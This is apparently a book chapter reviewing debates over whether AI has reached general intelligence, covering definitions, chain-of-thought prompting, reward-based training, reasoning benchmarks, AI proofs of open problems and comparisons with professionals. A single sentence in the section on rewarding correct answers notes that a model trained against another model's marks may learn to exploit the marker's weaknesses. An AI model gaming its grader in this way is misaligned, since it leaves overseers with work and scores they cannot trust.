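They concluded that the best models had passed the first two, and that the third is more than anyone requires of a person. They argued that people judge one another's intelligence from conversation and behaviour, so should judge machines the same way.

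Several philosophers were unconvinced, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* collects their replies. Daniel Story thought the definition shifted. The commentary begins by describing general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Some of those tasks involve moving around and handling things, but Chen and his colleagues call it anthropocentric to require a body. They give the example of Stephen Hawking, who communicated mostly through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it. Story's objection seems right, because it is hard to define general intelligence by what humans can do while refusing to treat humans as the standard.

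Will Conner raised a different problem, that a general intelligence may have to form its own goals in new situations and pursue them. Chen and his colleagues answer that the Oracle of Delphi spoke only when asked a question, and that an oracle that always answered correctly would still be intelligent. Conner thought this answer needed far more argument. He also objected to their examples of intelligence without a body, such as a brain in a vat, because something might be intelligent without being *generally* intelligent. The same doubt applies to the oracle, because it only answers questions, and plenty of work consists of noticing what needs doing before anyone asks.

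Tim Maudlin went further and denied that good answers are enough for any intelligence at all. He argued that a giant table could in principle list a suitable reply to every possible conversation, and nobody would call the table intelligent. The table would be absurdly large, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 sequences of 100 words and the visible universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin considers the size irrelevant because his point is about what the word "intelligence" means. He may be right about the word, but someone who wants to know what a system can do has less reason to care, since the table would have enormous breadth.

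*Nature* also published a reply from critics of the benchmark evidence. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that test scores are weak evidence of how a system copes with unfamiliar situations. Developers can train on the test questions or on very similar material, and the resulting model may do worse when conditions change slightly. They also describe an experiment in which models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident verdicts.

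That experiment is better evidence than a list of silly mistakes, because knowing when to withhold judgement matters in nearly every job. The economic evidence they cite is harder to interpret. One economist estimated that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but such an estimate depends on how fast businesses adopt AI as well as on what AI can do. They also discounted AI proofs of open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, because some of those problems were obscure and the methods were familiar. The proofs of famous conjectures later in 2026 greatly weaken that argument, but they don't affect the point about withholding judgement.

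Quattrociocchi and colleagues add that AGI originally meant robust competence in a wide range of environments, and that people have since diluted that meaning, partly by defining AGI in economic terms. But practical work was part of the idea from the start. Morris and colleagues trace the term to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud, who had in mind systems that could do work in industry or war that would otherwise need human intelligence.

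Definitions of AGI differ so much that the same evidence can lead to opposite verdicts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. The claim passed only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on levels, on a profile of human abilities, or on how efficiently a system learns, and there was too little evidence to judge it under economic definitions. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, and the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so individual verdicts may be out of date, but the definitions clearly disagree.

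*Turing cycles* (2026), another reply to Chen and his colleagues, argues that the question of whether AI has human-level intelligence is poorly posed. It treats human-level intelligence as a mix of different abilities, so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another.

A few critics still argue that AGI is impossible. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) claims that building it would require modelling systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. This assumes that a machine has to contain a model of a human mind, or something equally complicated, to do what humans do. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without a model of how he thought. The assumption could still be true of some other tasks, but it needs a separate argument for each.

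### Strange intelligence

Critics of language models often point to a ridiculous mistake and conclude that the model can't be intelligent. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that this inference makes sense only if all minds belong on a single scale, where failing at something very easy would put a system near the bottom. They think of intelligence instead as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are many goals and environments, and a system can be excellent with some and hopeless with others.

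They call human intelligence familiar and AI's strange, meaning only that AI's strengths and weaknesses are not where people expect them. For example, an image-recognition program may identify thousands of objects correctly and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle after changes to the image that no person would notice. Some researchers took such errors as proof that these programs had learned nothing real, but later experiments found that the programs were responding consistently to features of the image that people can't see. Humans also have odd failures, such as being fooled by optical illusions, and nobody thinks these show a lack of general intelligence.

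The argument also weakens enthusiasts' claims. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but this doesn't show that they have the other abilities that may go with a high score in people.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that there is no sharp break between narrow and general intelligence, and no single correct way to combine many abilities into one number. The two systems in the earlier table, which both averaged 60, illustrate the second claim. If translation counts twice, System B's average rises to 66.5. If the delivery round counts twice instead, it falls to about 52. System A stays at 60 both times, so the choice of weights decides which system comes out ahead. But a system that is better than another at every task is better overall on any sensible weighting, so one model can still be more capable than its predecessor.

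Their defence of odd errors covers single failures and small groups of them. If a system fails strangely at a large share of the tasks people want done, it has less general intelligence by their definition. Odd errors also matter a great deal to anyone relying on the system, as KataGo's losses to the ring attack showed.

### Adaptability instead of generality

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) want to give up generality as a goal. One of them, Yann LeCun, had earlier defended deep learning against Marcus. They argue that humans aren't general. Evolution made people good at what survival required, and people don't notice what they can't do. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but he plays badly compared with a computer.

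Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that a human brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can learn only a tiny fraction of possible tasks. This is true, but most possible tasks interest no one. Humans can learn a very wide variety of the tasks people care about, which is probably all that most people mean by "general".

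One proposed goal is superhuman adaptable intelligence, meaning a system that can learn to outperform humans at any task humans do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. The system doesn't need to be able to do all of these tasks at the outset. Progress is measured by how quickly it learns a new skill.

They argue that specialists should win because no learning method is best for every problem (the "no free lunch" theorem) and because training on several tasks at once can make a system worse at each. Their slogan is that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the AI that folds laundry. The theorem is weaker support than it seems, because it covers all possible problems, including ones with no pattern at all. Real tasks often have a lot in common, so learning one can help with another.

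GPT-3's results show that a generalist model can beat specialized models but is not guaranteed to. *A survey on GPT-3* reports that GPT-3 scored 71.2% on a set of trivia questions, where the best fine-tuned model scored 68.0%. On a set of easy school science questions, GPT-3 scored 70.1% and the best fine-tuned model scored 92.0%.

Speed of learning is also harder to measure than Goldfeder and colleagues suggest. AlphaZero learned chess very quickly by the clock but needed an enormous number of games. The comparison also depends on how well the system must learn the task. If mediocre performance is enough, a system that reaches it in an hour and then stops improving is faster than one that takes a week to surpass everyone, but it never reaches the higher level.

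Similar problems arose in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test. The most striking evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games without instructions, which measures adaptability about as well as any benchmark does. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

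Which score is relevant depends on what counts as the system. 吴 (2026) suggests in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("What would it take for AGI to have really arrived?") that the lower score is closer to the ability of the model alone, and the higher score to that of a complete, specially adapted system. The higher score is arguably the fairer comparison with people, since they keep their memories from one minute to the next. ARC Prize, which ran the test, said that it did not claim Astra was AGI. Astra scored 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which resembles real office work. Learning a short game quickly, with immediate feedback, evidently doesn't guarantee success in long office procedures with vague goals.

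## 2022 to 2026: logical reasoning put to the test

Much of the dispute about language models was over whether they could reason. Between 2022 and 2026, researchers tested this with school arithmetic, puzzles, competition problems and finally open questions in mathematics. The models improved greatly, partly because developers learned to get better reasoning from them by having them write out their steps and by rewarding them for correct answers.

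### Writing out the steps

Suppose a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, show a language model answering 27 when it had to give the number straight away. They then put a worked example in the prompt, with the reasoning included, and the model answered in the same style:

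1. The cafeteria had 23 apples.
2. It used 20, and 23 − 20 = 3.
3. It bought 6 more, and 3 + 6 = 9.

This technique, chain-of-thought prompting, takes advantage of the fact that a language model produces one token at a time and does roughly the same amount of calculation for each. To answer directly, the model must do both the subtraction and the addition before it writes anything. Once it has written "3", that number is part of its input, and it only has to calculate 3 + 6.

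With eight worked examples in the prompt, the largest GPT and PaLM models more than doubled their scores on GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems. These examples helped little on one-step problems. Smaller models got worse because they wrote fluent steps that made no sense.

The extra tokens alone did not explain the improvement. When Wei and colleagues had a model write a row of dots instead of reasoning, it did no better than when it answered directly. Putting the reasoning after the answer didn't help either. They also read 50 solutions with correct answers and found that the reasoning was sound in 48 and that the other two were right by luck.

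Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers to find out where chain-of-thought prompting helps. The average gain was 14.2 percentage points on symbol manipulation, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects, up to 95% of the gain came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the response.

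The technique doesn't suit some questions, such as where on a river an upright cup would catch water on a sunny day. The answer is a waterfall, and there is no agreed procedure for finding it.

### Rewarding correct answers

Training on verifiable rewards changes a model's weights, whereas chain-of-thought prompting uses whatever the model has already learned. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training in which a program checks whether a model's answers are correct. Earlier methods often used a second model to estimate which answers people would prefer.

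*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the procedure in detail. Applied to the apples, it would work like this:

1. The model writes 16 solutions to the problem.
2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, 9. A right answer earns a reward of 1, and a wrong one earns 0.
3. The program works out how much better or worse each solution did than the group: advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards.
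4. Training adjusts the weights to make solutions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable.

If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right solution then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is right, its advantage is about 3.9, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the comparison. It therefore needs problems that it can solve some of the time. (DeepSeek also rewarded the correct format and limited how far the weights could move.)

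Training that rewards correct answers doesn't require anyone to show the model how to reason. DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, only in this way. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. Its solutions grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. AlphaZero had improved in a similar way, with rewards for winning games. R1-Zero, however, started from a model already trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, which could produce plausible solutions for the training to select from.

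The two techniques help with much the same tasks, for different reasons. Writing out steps helps when each step follows definite rules, and training with rewards requires a reliable way to check the result. Mathematics and programming meet both conditions, but essay writing does not follow definite rules, and no program can reliably tell a good essay from a bad one. If another model marks the essays, the model in training may learn to exploit the marker's weaknesses instead of writing well.

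R1-Zero's skill at competition mathematics did not make it good at ordinary requests. It scored 77.9% on AIME, a mathematics competition, but only 24.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers to everyday requests. The AlpacaEval score was low partly because of poor presentation, as the model sometimes mixed English and Chinese. After DeepSeek added other kinds of training, including on human preferences, the final model scored 87.6% on AlpacaEval and 79.8% on AIME.

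### Forecasts for mathematics

Before these techniques were common, several people had made numerical forecasts of how fast AI would improve at mathematics. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group had created a benchmark of competition problems called MATH, started a contest for professional forecasters. The best system then scored 6.9% on MATH. Steinhardt reports the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*, and the next year's in *AI forecasting two years in*.

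In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who disagreed about how AI would develop, gave odds on AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading math contest for school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* sets out the terms. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews its author's later forecast about research.

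| Made | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Best MATH score in June 2022: 12.7% | 50.3% |
| 2021 | Best MATH score in June 2025: just over 50% | Reached three years early; DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% on a 500-problem version in January 2025 |
| November 2021 | Olympiad gold by 2025: under 8% (Christiano), over 16% (Yudkowsky) | Gold in July 2025 |
| July 2022 | Steinhardt's own range for MATH in June 2023 | Slightly below his middle estimate |
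| January 2026 | AI will not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026 | Its author first judged it wrong, then found the case more ambiguous |

The 2021 forecasters were not unusually cautious. Steinhardt had thought their prediction for 2025 was too high, and at least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. Their miss looks a little worse because the 50.3% result came out on the day the forecast closed. But they slightly overestimated progress on recognising images altered to fool a network.

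Christiano and Yudkowsky both thought a gold medal unlikely, so the result supports Yudkowsky only modestly. Because Yudkowsky's probability was about twice his own, Christiano suggested counting the result as a factor of two in Yudkowsky's favour. He had also written in advance that a gold might raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

A former Olympiad medallist objected at the time that winning gold would not require general ability. In some years, a program with separate solvers for geometry and certain kinds of equation might score 35 of the 42 points without being able to solve the hardest problem. Google DeepMind's 2024 entry somewhat resembled such a program. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that its two specialised systems scored 28 points, a silver-medal standard, but that experts had to translate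 the problems into formal language and the systems needed days of computing. In 2025 Gemini Deep Think scored 35, a gold-medal standard, within the human time limit. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

In 2026, systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu got perfect scores, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (July 2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants did so, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (July 2026). The AI systems therefore matched the best contestants but could not beat them, because 100% is the maximum score.

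### Five small kiwis

Critics suspected that high scores came from matching problems to similar ones in the training data. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple tested this in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. They gave these to 25 models, along with harder versions that needed more steps. They also made versions with a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer.

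In one of these, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are rather small. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original questions (%) | New names and numbers (%) | Two relevant clauses added (%) | Irrelevant clause added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
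| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and were trying to reproduce steps from their training data. They regarded even small changes in accuracy between versions of the test as suspicious, but some variation is inevitable. A model with a fixed 79% chance of getting each question right would typically score about 4 points above or below 79% on a set of 100 questions, and Gemma's scores varied by about 3 points.

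Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test of new names and numbers on 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only 8. The new versions tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, and accounting for this removed the effect in 4 of the 8. This greatly weakens the claim that changing names and numbers makes the models fail. It doesn't affect the results for irrelevant clauses, which Długosz and colleagues did not retest.

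Irrelevant clauses had a large effect, which appeared even in models that handled extra relevant steps well. A schoolchild might also subtract the five kiwis, since numbers in word problems usually matter, but GSM-Symbolic had no human baseline to test this. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* uses the kiwi problem to illustrate how AI can win Olympiad medals and still fail at elementary questions. The example was dated by 2026, when *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* used the same 100 problems and found that distracting text caused only one of the tested models, the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini, to collapse.

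Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, looked for the cause inside Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model with 80 layers. One of their problems concerns a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. Just before the model gives its answer, its layers appear to work in stages:

1. By layer 22, details such as the ducks have dropped out.
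2. By layer 36, the model has settled on a plan, such as (x − y − z) × u.
3. Around layer 40, the numbers enter: (16 − 3 − 4) × 2.
4. By layer 80, the answer is there: 18.

Qu and Gomes could detect the ducks, the numbers and the answer directly in the model's activations. They inferred the planning stage by copying activations from one problem into another that needed an extra operation, and seeing how this changed the model's output. An irrelevant clause disrupts the planning stage. Adjusting the strength of a small set of components fixed about half of the resulting errors.

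This result supports a view between the two extremes. A model that plans an operation before filling in the numbers has learned something very like a rule with variables, which critics said networks lacked. But the same model can apply the wrong rule when a problem includes an irrelevant detail, such as the small size of some fruit.

### Longer puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues, tested models trained to reason on puzzles that can be made steadily harder without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and can never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With N discs, the shortest solution has 2^N − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also present. The puzzle is related to missionaries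 and cannibals, which the General Problem Solver could handle.

On easy puzzles, ordinary language models often did better than the reasoning models. As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models' accuracy eventually fell to zero. They also wrote less as the puzzles neared the size at which they failed. Giving them the algorithm made no meaningful difference in the Tower of Hanoi or in a less familiar puzzle about jumping checkers. Shojaee and colleagues took this to mean that the models had trouble carrying out logical steps, as well as finding a solution.

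*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes one of the critics' two main objections, pointing out that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models had already failed on smaller puzzles that did have solutions. The main finding for River Crossing therefore still holds, though the failures on impossible puzzles should not count.

The other objection is that some answers were too long for the models to write out. A 15-disc tower takes 32,767 moves. At ten tokens per move, that is more than 300,000 tokens, which was beyond the models' limits. In *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Lawsen asked several models to write a program that prints the solution instead. They did so with very high accuracy, in under 5,000 tokens.

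That shows the models had learned the method or could derive it. The Tower of Hanoi is a famous puzzle, though, so their training data probably included such programs. The limit also doesn't explain every failure, since ten discs take only 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens.

Occasional slips could also produce a sudden collapse. Suppose a model knows the method perfectly but makes a mistake once in every 1,000 moves:

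| Discs | Moves | Chance of a flawless solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | Practically zero |

A careful person writing out moves by hand would show the same pattern. The collapse is therefore good evidence that the models were unreliable over long sequences, but weak evidence that they had no grasp of the rule.

Output limits still affected later tests. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) asked seven openly available models whether all the logical conditions in a set could be true together. One model often ran out of space before finishing its answer. The test did prevent models from getting misleadingly high scores by usually guessing "yes", because each yes answer had to include a combination of true and false values that met all the conditions.

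### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

Many of these tests used familiar kinds of problem, but the ARC-AGI benchmarks were designed to make a system work out an unfamiliar rule each time. Margondai and colleagues note that when ARC-AGI-2 appeared in 2025, people succeeded in 62% of 13,405 recorded attempts, taking a median of 2.2 minutes. Leading AI systems scored under 5%. Chollet and colleagues reported a score of 3% for OpenAI's o3 in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025).

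ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, followed in March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that leading models scored under 1% at launch. Scores rose within months. The November results in the table come from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, which quotes ARC Prize, and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up (%) | ARC-AGI-3, adapted set-up (%) |
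|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3 | – | – |
| March 2026 | Leading models | – | Under 1 | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 79 | – |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8 | 70.3 | 100 |

Scores are comparable only within the same set-up. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, the highest in the table, with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up, Claude Fable 5.2 was ahead by almost nine points.

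Even the standard scores are a serious problem for the view that networks do well only on cases close to their training data, because a player of ARC-AGI-3 has to discover both the goal and the rules by trial and error. Developers may have trained their models on similar games, which would make the task more familiar, but the models would still have to work out the rules of each new game.

### Proofs of open problems

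A model cannot copy the proof of an open problem from its training data, because nobody has written one. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles two other central conjectures in every dimension. One of them, the Kakeya conjecture, concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle. Mathematicians had proved its three-dimensional case only in 2025. OpenAI describes the work in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026).

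The models found the proof on 18 October, and a version in Lean was ready the next day. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from axioms, definitions or earlier results according to fixed rules. It would accept the Logic Theorist's three-line proof about rain for the same reason it would accept a proof of hundreds of pages. Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, so a person still has to read the statement and its definitions.

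On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem is about operators, which turn each vector in a space into another vector. If an operator rotates ordinary space around an axis, for example, every vector along the axis stays on it, so the axis is an invariant subspace. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional separable complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero vector alone and the whole space.

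Claude's paper proves that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no by constructing an operator that has no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version of it.

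An AI proof may also contain new ideas. On 6 October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is extremely hard. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof contains a completely new construction. This proof also came with a version in Lean.

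Before these three proofs appeared, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had criticised AI companies for using famous problems as a benchmark. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, September 2026), they accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but objected that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, the real goal of mathematics.

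Proofs of famous conjectures have usually advanced mathematics, because people generally have to develop new understanding to find them and can then explain it to others. A machine-checked proof that nobody understands could settle a question without advancing mathematics much. This is a strong objection to using famous problems to measure progress in mathematics, but a weaker one to using them as evidence of reasoning, because finding a valid proof of an open problem is difficult whether or not anyone learns from it.

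### What is left of the symbolic argument?

The first of the three claims about networks and rules, that networks cannot represent rules with variables, had been false since 1943. The results from 2022 to 2026 refute the second, that networks cannot learn such rules from data. Models learned to apply rules of inference to new mathematical objects well enough to prove theorems that specialists had failed to prove. Saba's prediction that language models would never perform high-level reasoning was also wrong, assuming that a correct new proof demonstrates such reasoning.

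The third claim, that networks will not learn rules reliably, is still open. A proof shows what a model can do at its best, but not how often it makes mistakes. The kiwi problem and the Tower of Hanoi showed that earlier models were unreliable, though later models improved a good deal.

Defenders of symbolic AI can still argue that these successes support them. A chain of thought is a sequence of symbols that the model writes and then reads, which is close to what Newell and Simon meant by a physical symbol system. Lean and the programs that mark mathematics answers follow explicit rules. Sprague and colleagues found that models did better when they wrote a formal plan and left a symbolic solver to carry it out than when they did both themselves. In Lawsen's test, the model also wrote a program for a conventional computer to carry out the moves. Marcus had long recommended such hybrids.

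This is a reasonable description of many of the systems, and the evidence for combining networks with symbolic tools is strong. But the networks chose which of countless permitted steps to take, which was the hardest part for the symbolic programs of the 1950s. Nobody gave R1-Zero rules for solving competition problems. Gemini Deep Think worked in ordinary language when it won its gold, and the Lean version of the local smoothing proof came a day after the original. Symbols were very useful for recording and checking reasoning, but engineers did not have to build the rules of reasoning into the network.

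## 2023 to 2026: AI systems compared with professionals

Most professional work is more varied than proving conjectures, and a proof checker cannot grade it. Consultants recommend brands, jewellers redraw rings, and researchers decide which experiment to run next. Since 2023, several groups have given such work both to AI systems and to the people who normally do it. In some of these comparisons AI systems clearly beat experts, and in others they fail at most of what they attempt. The results vary partly because the work differs and partly because the tests define success differently.

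### The consulting experiment

The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from a 2023 experiment that Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran with the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group and describe in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026). The 758 participants were consultants at the firm. Each first did a task without AI, which gave the researchers a measure of ordinary ability. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in how to use it. Good performance could affect a consultant's bonus, so participants had a reason to try.

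About half of the consultants invented a shoe for a neglected market and planned its launch through 18 tasks, such as proposing ten ideas, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. Three people graded each answer out of 10. The other half had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with people inside the company. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed which brand was the right answer.

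| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe project: average grade | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe project: tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand problem: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand problem: minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand problem: coherence rating | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

GPT-4 improved the consultants' work on the shoe project on every measure, and the weaker consultants gained the most. On the brand problem it made consultants faster but more often wrong, and the ones with training did worst. Four in ten of their recommendations were wrong, but the recommendations got higher ratings for coherence, so a manager reading them would have had little warning of the errors.

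The experiment is good evidence that AI can help with one task and do harm on another that looks about equally hard to an experienced consultant. It can't show how common each kind of task is, because the researchers tried several versions of the brand problem until they had one that GPT-4 would get wrong. It also compares consultants with and without AI, so it doesn't show how GPT-4 would have done alone.

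Dell'Acqua and colleagues expected the frontier to move, and it has moved a long way. AI companies now sell agents, language models that can use software and carry out many steps without help. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* tests agents on consulting, investment banking and corporate law. Its tasks take several hours and require ordinary office software, whereas the brand problem took an unaided consultant 38 minutes. In September 2026 the best agent scored 75.5%, though a consultant who got a quarter of such work wrong would probably lose the job.

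### GDPval: one piece of work, judged blind

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark compares AI systems' work with that of professionals. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and a finished product such as a slide deck, a spreadsheet or a design drawing. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

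Other professionals from the same occupation judge the work. They see the request and rank two or more unlabelled pieces of work, which takes over an hour per comparison. A model succeeds if the judge prefers its work to the human expert's or thinks the two are equally good. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models OpenAI tested, succeeded 47.6% of the time on the 220 tasks used for the published results. Judges most often marked Claude down for not fully following the instructions.

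The judging wasn't perfectly blind. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, for example, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A judge with strong feelings about AI could sometimes have guessed which work was AI-generated and let those feelings affect the verdict.

Later models did considerably better. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professionals about 71% of the time. Results from 2026 are harder to interpret. Model Intelligence Tracker's *AI Benchmark Update* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first on a version of the benchmark called GDPval-AA in June 2026, with an Elo rating of 1932, but that rating compares it only with other models.

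### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept it?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 complete projects, most of them past work that the researchers bought from freelancers on the website Upwork. Each project includes the client's brief, any files the freelancer received, and what the freelancer delivered. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, although half took less than 11.5 hours. The work includes architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis.

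Evaluators study the brief and the freelancer's version. The AI system's version passes if they judge that it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's does and that a reasonable client would accept it as the work they had paid for. The automation rate is the proportion of projects that pass.

In one project, a client wanted to see an engagement ring with a marquise-cut stone instead of its emerald-cut one, as a 3D model and as realistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. Claude Fable 5 produced a much better ring than earlier AI models had, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude and rounded, so a client would not have accepted it. In another project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom. It delivered an attractive picture from an image generator and a malformed 3D model that didn't match the picture.

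The best agent of October 2025 had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the figures from July 2026:

| System | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

Some reports give 16.1% for Fable 5. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) ("The big ranking of AI at work") explains that US export controls interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects. Fable 5 would have reached 14.6% even if it had failed the remaining 22, so the interruption hardly affects the comparison.

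Better models account for only part of the increase. In the July tests, a second agent criticised each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. Each agent also had up to 24 hours and a desktop with over 30 professional applications. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, three times the usual amount, because it costs more to run. The rates therefore describe a model together with its tools and budget, as an employer would use it.

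Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time. This shows little when almost every project fails, because two evaluators who each rejected 97.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. Agreement rates will be more informative now that more projects pass.

### Why 47.6% and 2.5% can both be right

The GDPval and Remote Labor Index papers came out at about the same time in 2025, and both compared AI systems with experienced professionals. The highest score was 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, a gap that needs explaining.

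Producing work that judges prefer is easier than producing work that a client would accept. GDPval judges must rank the products even if all of them contain mistakes, so a model can win with work that its client would send back. The Remote Labor Index uses the freelancer's work as the standard, and the AI system's version fails if it has one serious flaw.

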